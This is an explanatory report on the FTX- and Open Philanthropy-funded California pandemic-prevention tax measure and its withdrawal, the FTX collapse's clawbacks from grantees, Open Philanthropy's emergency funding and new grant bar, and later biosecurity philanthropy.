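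That October, the campaign's lawyer, George Yin, sent the state the measure's final wording in *Submission of Text Amendment & Request for Title and Summary* (2021). Californians would pay an extra 0.75% on taxable income above $5 million for ten years. Someone with a taxable income of $8 million would pay an extra $22,500 a year, which is 0.75% of $3 million. Half of that, $11,250, would go to a new California Institute for Pandemic Prevention. Public health programs and school improvements such as better ventilation would get $5,625 each.

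Taxpayers could not use credits to reduce the new tax. The measure also set aside California's usual rule for married couples, which taxes a joint income as if each spouse had earned half. A couple with a joint income of $8 million would owe $22,500 under the measure, but would have owed none of the new tax under the usual rule because each spouse would have been treated as earning $4 million.

The Legislative Analyst's Office (2021), the state legislature's non-partisan budget adviser, estimated that the tax would raise $500 million to $1.5 billion a year. The range is wide because the incomes of the very rich vary with the markets. The institute would receive half, or $250 million to $750 million a year.

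The institute would make grants for metagenomic sequencing, the method behind the early detection centre on Snyder-Beattie and Alley's list. Even the low estimate of its funding was at least five times what they expected such a centre to cost, but the institute could also support research, training and the monitoring of farm animals. It had to aim to spend at least half of its grant money on getting technology into use, through clinical studies, pilot projects and regulatory approval.

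The measure would also have written the institute into the state constitution and barred the governor and legislature from spending its revenue on anything else. The governor would have appointed seven of the nine board members, but they would have needed specified expertise. California's association of local health officers preferred this arrangement to ordinary budget money because voters' decisions are harder to undo. A governor had good reason to dislike it, since the state could not redirect the money in a bad year.

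The California Medical Association supported the tax. The Howard Jarvis Taxpayers Association opposed it, arguing that the state had a surplus of nearly $50 billion and that high taxes were driving wealthy people away. The California Teachers Association also opposed it, although a quarter of the money would have gone to schools. Governor Gavin Newsom's office would not say whether he supported the measure (KFF Health News' *Tech Titans Want the Richest Californians to Pay for Pandemic Preparedness*).

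### Who paid for the campaign

Alameda sent GAP $12 million in late 2021 and early 2022, and GAP passed the same amount to the campaign committee, Californians Against Pandemics. Open Philanthropy's political arm gave about $10 million. These figures come from state filings described in the Los Angeles Times' *What's the fate of California's pandemic preparedness ballot measure*, which put the total raised at more than $21 million. Alameda and Open Philanthropy's political arm supplied almost all of it.

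Open Philanthropy's grant page gives a higher figure, $11.1 million over two years. That is the amount Open Philanthropy recommended, whereas the filings show what the committee received. Open Philanthropy revised its amount in July 2022, just after the campaign missed that year's ballot. The last $1.1 million or so most likely never reached the committee, or reached it in a form that the newspaper did not count, but neither organisation has explained the gap. The filings also listed $38,519.75 of legal and accounting help from Open Philanthropy in 2023, but that is far too little to account for the difference, and both sides called the entry a clerical error.

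The measure appealed to funders because a campaign costing about $22 million might have raised at least $5 billion over ten years, more than 200 times as much. This ratio overstates the benefit, since the money would have come from taxpayers who might have used it well themselves, but it was large enough that a donor could accept a high chance of losing. Open Philanthropy classed its $11.1 million grant as biosecurity, and the grant was more than twice the size of its direct investment in Alvea.

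### From the 2022 ballot to the 2024 deal

The campaign collected enough signatures for the November 2022 ballot but deliberately missed it by a day. Officials found more than 1.1 million valid signatures, above the 997,139 required. The backers probably submitted them on May 5, the date given in Ballotpedia's *Initiative to provide funding for pandemic detection and prevention programs qualifies*, since Ballotpedia reported the submission that month in *Ballot initiative proponents turn in 1.5 million signatures for income tax*. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California's public health tax is dead for the year*, however, they submitted the signatures on July 1, one day after the deadline, so that the measure would go to voters in 2024 instead. Ballotpedia describes July 1 as the deadline for officials to verify the signatures, but both accounts have the measure missing the 2022 ballot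 by one day.

Henderson attributed the delay to the economy. Inflation was high, voters were worried about a recession, and the campaign did not have Newsom's support. Govern For California, a political group that opposed the tax, also took some credit. In *Good News/Bad News*, the group recalled persuading the sponsors to withdraw in 2022, which left it free to fight another tax on high incomes, backed by the ride-hailing company Lyft. Voters rejected that measure in November.

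The delay came four months before FTX's bankruptcy, so the bankruptcy cannot explain it. The campaign's money troubles also began before the bankruptcy. By November 2023 the committee had $78.56 left and had received no cash for 15 months, so its last contribution arrived around August 2022, after the crypto market had fallen. The bankruptcy made recovery much harder. A political scientist told the Los Angeles Times that opponents would ask why a convicted criminal should get to write California's laws.

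Open Philanthropy could have rescued the measure but chose not to. Its spokesman said only that it had supported the measure before and was not doing so for 2023–2024. Either the association with Bankman-Fried or the cost of a full campaign without a second large donor would have been reason enough.

Henderson could still use the measure to bargain. Since 2014, California has let sponsors withdraw a measure after collecting the signatures, and some groups use this to win concessions from the legislature. CalMatters (2024) counted five such deals in about a week in June 2024, more than in any previous election, including one with Californians Against Pandemics. The sponsors withdrew the tax measure on June 27 (California Secretary of State's *Proponents Withdraw Initiative to Provide Funding for Pandemic Detection and Prevention* (2024)).

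### What the deal gave

In July 2022 the campaign was willing to give up the tax in exchange for more money for local health departments, safety upgrades in schools and a state institute to detect new viruses. In 2024 it accepted much less. The state moved an existing research program, the California Initiative to Advance Precision Medicine, into its health agency and expanded it to include pandemic prevention. Precision medicine tailors treatment to a patient's genes, behaviour and environment. *California to focus on pandemic preparedness and prevention through precision medicine research* (Office of Governor Gavin Newsom, 2024) argued that precision medicine's diagnostic tools could help detect outbreaks early.

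Philanthropists had spent about $22 million trying to get the state to pay for pandemic prevention, but the announcement did not promise any money. The new law did make it easier for philanthropists to fund this work, by authorising the health agency to accept money from outside the state government for projects to prevent or limit outbreaks. CHEAC's *General Government Trailer Bill Summary* (2024), written by an association of county health executives that had endorsed the tax, describes this authorisation.

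The program is also small. CalHHS's *Celebrating Ten Years of State-funded Precision Medicine Research* (2026), from the state health agency, put the program's total appropriations since 2015 at $67 million, about a quarter of what the institute would have received in one year on the low estimate. An early grant, made years before the deal, supported infectious disease diagnostics that later helped track Covid-19 variants. By March 2026 the program had four research areas, and none was pandemic prevention. Later that year it awarded $6.2 million to four teams working on rare childhood diseases, liver disease, hereditary conditions and dementia (CalHHS's *California Grants $6.2 Million to Support Community-Focused Representative Precision Medicine Research*). On this evidence, the deal did not affect what the program funded, even though it changed what the program was allowed to fund.

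### GAP's end and the return of political donations

GAP seems to have stopped operating when its funding ended. The brothers had stopped contributing to the California campaign before November 2022, and FTX's failure then removed GAP's main source of money. The latest bill on ProPublica's list of GAP's lobbying is a stopgap budget for the 2023 fiscal year.

At Sam Bankman-Fried's trial, former employees testified that he had directed them to use customers' money for political contributions, among other things. In late 2023 it was unclear whether FTX's creditors would try to recover the $12 million that Alameda had given the California campaign, which by then had almost no money left. Protect Our Future had also spent what it raised.

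The large party committees had new income and could pay. Politicians and committees promised refunds within days of the bankruptcy, but most took years to reach agreements with the Justice Department or the FTX estate. More than a dozen groups, most of them aligned with the Democrats, did so in November 2024. NOTUS's *Political Committees Are Still Forfeiting Crypto Kingpins' Tainted Contributions* found that some were still paying during the 2026 midterm campaign. These are the super PACs whose payments it listed:

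| Super PAC | Party it supports | Payments reported | Still owed |
|---|---|---|---|
| House Majority PAC | Democratic | $6M in November 2024 | Nothing |
| Senate Majority PAC | Democratic | $2M in December 2024 and December 2025 | $1M |
| Future Forward | Democratic | $3.35M in February 2025 (latest payment) | Not reported |
| Women Vote | Democratic | $650,000 in April 2026 (latest payment) | $650,000 |
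| Congressional Leadership Fund | Republican | $825,000 in July 2025 | Terms not public |
| Senate Leadership Fund | Republican | $1.05M in August 2025 | Terms not public |

The estate had sued six largely Republican-aligned groups, including the two Republican super PACs. It agreed to drop the suits in July 2025 without publishing the terms, so it is unclear how much of the FTX money the groups kept.

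## The collapse and Open Philanthropy's response to stranded grantees

The FTX companies filed for bankruptcy on November 11, 2022. According to Fortune (2022), the Future Fund's staff had resigned the day before. In their letter, Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues wrote that they could no longer process grants and had "fundamental questions about the legitimacy and integrity" of the businesses behind the fund. They expected many promised grants to go unpaid and offered to answer grantees' questions as private individuals.

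The fund left about $90 million in promised money unpaid, according to an unnamed source in Bloomberg News' *Sam Bankman-Fried's Red Flags Were Seen in All Corners of His Empire*. It had awarded $160 million by September 1, according to Kahn's (2022) *Sam Bankman-Fried pledged billions to charity*, so more than half of the money may never have reached anyone. The comparison is rough because the fund probably made more grants after September and some recipients turned theirs down.

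One of these was MITRE, whose treaty project was among the fund's announced grants. The fund offered it $485,000 in May for research on bioweapon security, but MITRE decided not to finalise the gift and asked for the grant to be removed from the fund's website. Our World in Data, which publishes statistics on global problems, refused $7.5 million after its own checks. Neither would tell Bloomberg News why. A lawyer at Withers thought it unfair to expect the same of every charity, since large investors such as Sequoia Capital had examined FTX with far greater resources and missed the fraud.

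### Unpaid promises and clawbacks

A grantee could lose money that FTX had promised but not yet paid. It could also have to return money it already had, even if it had spent it. Open Philanthropy's managing counsel explained the law within days of the bankruptcy, in *Thoughts on legal concerns surrounding the FTX situation* (2022). A bankruptcy estate may undo some earlier payments and share the proceeds among everyone the company owed. There are two main grounds for such a clawback:

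- A preference claim covers payments in the 90 days before the filing, which in this case meant from about August 11, 2022. It stops a failing company from favouring one creditor over the others.
- A fraudulent conveyance claim reaches back two years, and further under some state laws. The estate must show either that the company moved money to keep it from creditors, or that it was insolvent and got too little in return.

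A recipient can lose a fraudulent conveyance case without having done anything wrong. Charities would struggle to argue that they gave FTX fair value for its grants, because even excellent work on pandemics doesn't help FTX repay its customers. The only counterargument one forum reader could think of was that the gifts had improved FTX's reputation.

Open Philanthropy's counsel said the estate would "probably ask" for payments made in the last 90 days back. Another reader had spoken to lawyers who apparently thought preference claims were very unlikely to apply to Future Fund grantees. Both could have been right, since a demand letter is easy to send even when the case behind it is weak. Grantees with a binding promise of money could also file claims as creditors, but counsel warned that there might be nothing left for them.

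1Day Sooner, the advocacy group for trial volunteers, received $25,000 in May 2022 from North Dimension, one of the bankrupt FTX companies, and spent it. It received another $350,000 in August. The May payment was too early for a preference claim, but the August payment may not have been, depending on the day it arrived. 1Day Sooner had not spent the $350,000 and had no immediate plans to, so for the time being the money was of little more use than a grant that had been promised but not paid.

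Stanford University's Center for Innovation in Global Health had won $1.5 million from the Future Fund for seed grants on preventing the next pandemic. Cheney (2022) noted in *What will FTX's collapse mean for global health and development?* that Stanford took down its announcement after the collapse. Passing money on as seed grants exposes more people to the risk of clawbacks, because a bankruptcy estate can also pursue those who received the money from the first recipient.

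### ProPublica's pandemic reporting

ProPublica, a non-profit newsroom, suffered both kinds of loss. In February 2022 the Bankman-Fried family foundation, Building a Stronger Future, promised it $5 million over three years for reporting on Covid-19, laboratory security and preparedness. ProPublica planned to hire a team of seven. It received $1.6 million at the start and expected further payments in April 2023 and April 2024.

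On the day of the bankruptcy, ProPublica's leaders told staff that the foundation had put the remaining payments on hold. In December they decided to return the first payment and ended the relationship, which cancelled the other two, as Axios' *Scoop* (2022) reported. ProPublica planned to keep the money in a separate account until a bankruptcy judge or other authority decided who should get it back, according to a staff memo seen by Reuters.

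Eleven months later, in a November 2023 update to its original announcement, ProPublica (2022) reported that it had agreed to return the money to the FTX estate. It had promised to continue the reporting with other funds, so losing the whole $5 million did not necessarily end the project. A newsroom with many donors could switch to other funds more easily than a new non-profit that had hired its first staff with FTX money.

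### Open Philanthropy's call for applications

On November 16, five days after the bankruptcy, Open Philanthropy invited stranded grantees to apply for money. Its call, *Open Phil is seeking applications from grantees impacted by recent events*, covered biosecurity, AI risk and longtermist community building. People could apply if the Future Fund had not paid them in full, if they wanted to set FTX money aside for its creditors, or if the collapse had hurt them in another way, for instance because they had expected a grant from a Future Fund grantee. Staff confirmed that the call was open to groups with enough money for several months, and to those unwilling to pay employees with money they might have to return.

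Open Philanthropy kept the form short and, at least at first, told applicants to attach what they had sent the Future Fund instead of writing anything new. It aimed to answer within six weeks, or sooner in urgent cases, but warned that difficult decisions could take longer. It also invited other donors to get in touch if there was a serious chance they would give more than $250,000.

Open Philanthropy did not promise to replace the funding FTX had committed. It would judge applications by the same standard as any other longtermist grant, with some weight given to stability and continuity. It expected to refuse some applications, "possibly a sizeable fraction". This was a reasonable way to spend limited money, because the Future Fund had made many grants quickly and on the recommendation of outside regrantors. But it gave little security to someone who had left a job because of a Future Fund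 promise.

One forum reader suggested that Open Philanthropy could help more cheaply by guaranteeing to cover any clawback, so that grantees could keep working with the FTX money they had. A staff member replied that Open Philanthropy did not expect to offer this but was still working out details, and that worried grantees should apply anyway.

Another reader argued that guarantees could invite lawsuits. An estate that might ignore a small charity, the reader reasoned, would have good reason to sue one backed by a billionaire's foundation and to hold out for a larger settlement.

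The same reader still saw merit in the idea. Suppose a charity holds $100,000 of FTX money and has a one-in-five chance of losing it. Replacing the money costs a funder $100,000, while guaranteeing it costs $20,000 on average. Even if the guarantee raised the risk to one in two, the average cost would be only $50,000, plus any legal fees. A guarantee could make sense for a project that did not justify a new grant. It would not help people who felt morally obliged to return the money whatever a court decided. The reader suggested that a funder could match what these people gave back from their own pockets.

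### The pause and the new funding bar

Open Philanthropy's available assets lost almost half their value during 2022, as Berger later reported, partly because the share price of Facebook's parent company, Meta, fell. At the same time, the number of longtermist projects was growing, and FTX's former grantees needed a new funder.

In *Some comments on recent FTX-related events*, Holden Karnofsky, then Open Philanthropy's co-chief executive, announced a pause on most new longtermist commitments, including those in biosecurity. Urgent grants, especially small ones, could still go ahead if they were very likely to meet a higher standard. Open Philanthropy would also honour its existing commitments and protect its core grantees from harmful disruption. The pause ended around the end of December.

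In January 2023, Open Philanthropy's *We're no longer "pausing most new longtermist funding commitments"* explained the new funding bar, the minimum expected good per dollar that a grant must reach. Staff ranked nearly all of the longtermist grants from the previous 18 months, along with some made by FTX-linked funders. They ranked one grant above another if they would choose it when they could make only one of the two. Each team's head ranked that team's grants, and Karnofsky merged the lists. Sometimes the first $1 million of a grant ranked well above the next $1 million.

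They then worked out how much they could afford to spend each year if the money were to last 20 to 50 years. If capital earns a real return *r*, a fixed yearly payment that uses it up in *n* years is this share of the starting sum:

*r* / (1 − (1 + *r*)^−*n*)

With a 5% return, about 8% of the money could be granted each year for 20 years, or about 5.5% each year for 50 years. Every $1 billion would support grants of about $80 million or $55 million a year, respectively. The calculation assumed that longtermist work would get 30–50% of Open Philanthropy's money.

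Finally, staff divided the ranked grants into tiers and compared the cost of funding different numbers of tiers with what they could afford. They decided to fund everything in the top four tiers, and to fund grants in the fifth under certain conditions, such as when a grant took little time to investigate. About 40% of Open Philanthropy's own longtermist grantmaking from those 18 months, by dollar value, would have qualified for the top four tiers, and about 70% for the top five. Karnofsky's best single estimate was that 55% would still get funding.

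Stranded grantees therefore had to meet a standard that much of Open Philanthropy's own recent grantmaking would have failed. Karnofsky called the exercise "very messy" and stressed that the 45% that fell short were not bad grants. He still expected total longtermist spending to stay level or rise, because so many good projects now lacked a funder.

Some readers of the November announcement wanted Open Philanthropy to spend more for a year or so. The people and projects remained but the money had gone, so an extra dollar should have done more good than before. Others replied that FTX's support did not prove a project was worth funding, and suggested about three months of funding to help staff move on. A higher bar for funding is compatible with an extra dollar doing more good, since both follow from a shortage of money. Open Philanthropy had to choose how quickly to spend its capital, and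 it chose a pace that left room for its longtermist spending to roughly double.

Open Philanthropy did not publish the tiers or break the percentages down by field, so outsiders cannot tell how biosecurity fared. One reader feared that people would take a grant's tier as a verdict on the whole organisation. But a reader connected with Charity Entrepreneurship, the charity incubator, found it harder to judge what was required of biosecurity projects than of global health projects, and thought this uncertainty discouraged new founders.

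### What happened to the grantees

Open Philanthropy has not published how many stranded grantees it funded or how much they received. A reader asked on the forum five months after the call and got no public answer. Berger's review of 2022 lists the program under community growth, without an amount. Open Philanthropy's biosecurity totals may therefore leave out money that went to stranded biosecurity projects.

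In November 2024, the FTX estate sued SecureBio for $1.2 million (OffshoreAlert, *FTX Trading Ltd. et al v. SecureBio, Inc*, 2024). That is the full amount of SecureBio's Future Fund grant, which suggests that the fund had paid it before the collapse. Open Philanthropy's later grants to SecureBio therefore probably did not replace promised money that never arrived, though they could have helped it survive a repayment.

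The Council on Strategic Risks was still one of Open Philanthropy's biosecurity grantees in early 2023, according to a reader of the post on the new bar. It had been one since 2020, before the Future Fund existed, so the simplest explanation is that Open Philanthropy kept supporting work it already liked. The Institute for Progress is an even less clear case, because Open Philanthropy had started a separate program on innovation policy, the think tank's main subject. A later grant to it may have had nothing to do with pandemics or FTX.

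1Day Sooner may receive more money from the bankruptcy than it did from the Future Fund. Rheingans-Yoo's disputed gift is $650,000, while the organization's two Future Fund grants totaled $375,000.

### What the estate recovered from charities

By May 2024 the estate had collected about $70 million from more than 50 non-profits without suing them. Cleary (2024) gave this figure in *Report of Robert J. Cleary, Examiner*, an independent review for the bankruptcy court. The estate's lawyers worked through a list of more than 1,200 charitable donations, starting with the largest, and concluded that the smallest would cost more to recover than they were worth.

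The lawyers were weighing likely recoveries against costs, which supports the argument against clawback guarantees, because a rich guarantor would have made small charities more attractive targets. Even so, Open Philanthropy's counsel, who posts on the forum as Molly, knew of many recipients of less than $50,000 who had received demand letters.

The largest known repayment by a charity came from Effective Ventures, two linked charities that housed the Centre for Effective Altruism and other projects. It paid $26,786,503, equal to everything it had received from FTX and the FTX Foundation in 2022. If the $70 million includes this payment, it makes up more than a third of the total. Effective Ventures used money that had come from FTX or that other donors had agreed to put towards the settlement, so that new donations would not pay for it.

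The estate generally had two years from the bankruptcy filing to sue. As the deadline approached in November 2024, it filed more than 30 cases within a few days, according to White's *Not just one bad apple*. It filed the SecureBio suit three days before the deadline. In another suit, it sought $750,000 from On Ten Productions, which was to make a documentary on the origins of Covid-19. The estate alleged that no film had appeared, though On Ten released one in 2024.

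The estate argued in its suits against philanthropic groups that very few of FTX's donations had directly helped "the needy". Work to prevent a future pandemic will nearly always fail that test, because the people it might save are unknown and may not yet be born. The argument is stronger as a criticism of longtermist giving than as a legal claim, because a fraudulent conveyance claim based on inadequate value depends on what FTX got in return.

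Most of the remaining recipients are now protected because the deadline for the estate to sue has passed. According to *The FTX bankruptcy statute of limitations has expired*, grantees should be safe if the estate had not sued them by then and they had not signed an agreement to extend the deadline. A demand letter alone did not extend it. It is unclear how the SecureBio case ended.

Charities contributed little to repaying FTX's customers and other creditors. In July 2026 FTX (2026) announced a fifth distribution to creditors, of about $900 million. The $70 million from non-profits would have covered less than 8% of that payment. But a demand to return a founding grant could threaten a young organisation's existence.

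### Who has paid for biosecurity since

The collapse left Open Philanthropy as the main private funder of work on catastrophic pandemics. Open Philanthropy reported that its giving across all causes rose to more than $750 million in 2023. If about 30% went to longtermist work, as it had historically, that work received roughly $225 million, only part of it for biosecurity. The actual figure may differ because Open Philanthropy was reconsidering that split during the year.

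Open Philanthropy continued to give most of its biosecurity money to established organisations, including the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and the Nuclear Threat Initiative. It also made a smaller grant for health security policy in Australia. Inventors without an institution had the fewest alternatives after the Future Fund collapsed.

Other philanthropies, such as the Gates and Novo Nordisk foundations, fund pandemic work. But drugs for known families of viruses can appeal to any global health funder, while shelters or protective suits for an extreme outbreak appeal mainly to people who accept longtermist arguments.

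The scandal may also have made new donors harder to attract. Tim Ogden, board chair of the charity evaluator GiveWell, told Cheney he would worry that ridicule of longtermism could spread to pandemic preparedness. Angela Rasmussen criticised the Bankman-Frieds' giving itself, arguing that they had spent vast sums antagonising legitimate virologists in the name of improving biosecurity. Their money did support reporting on laboratory security and a film about the origins of Covid-19, but her description hardly fits much of the rest, which went to vaccines, drug trials and protective equipment.

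Open Philanthropy did not plan to fund the field forever. In its 2023 spending plan, it assumed that longtermist capital might run out in about 20 years and hoped that other funders would have arrived by then. Now called Coefficient Giving, it has since worked increasingly with donors other than Moskovitz and Tuna, which makes the field less dependent on one couple's fortune. But if new donors give on its advice, the same staff still decide which projects are worth funding, and an applicant they refuse has few other funders to approach.
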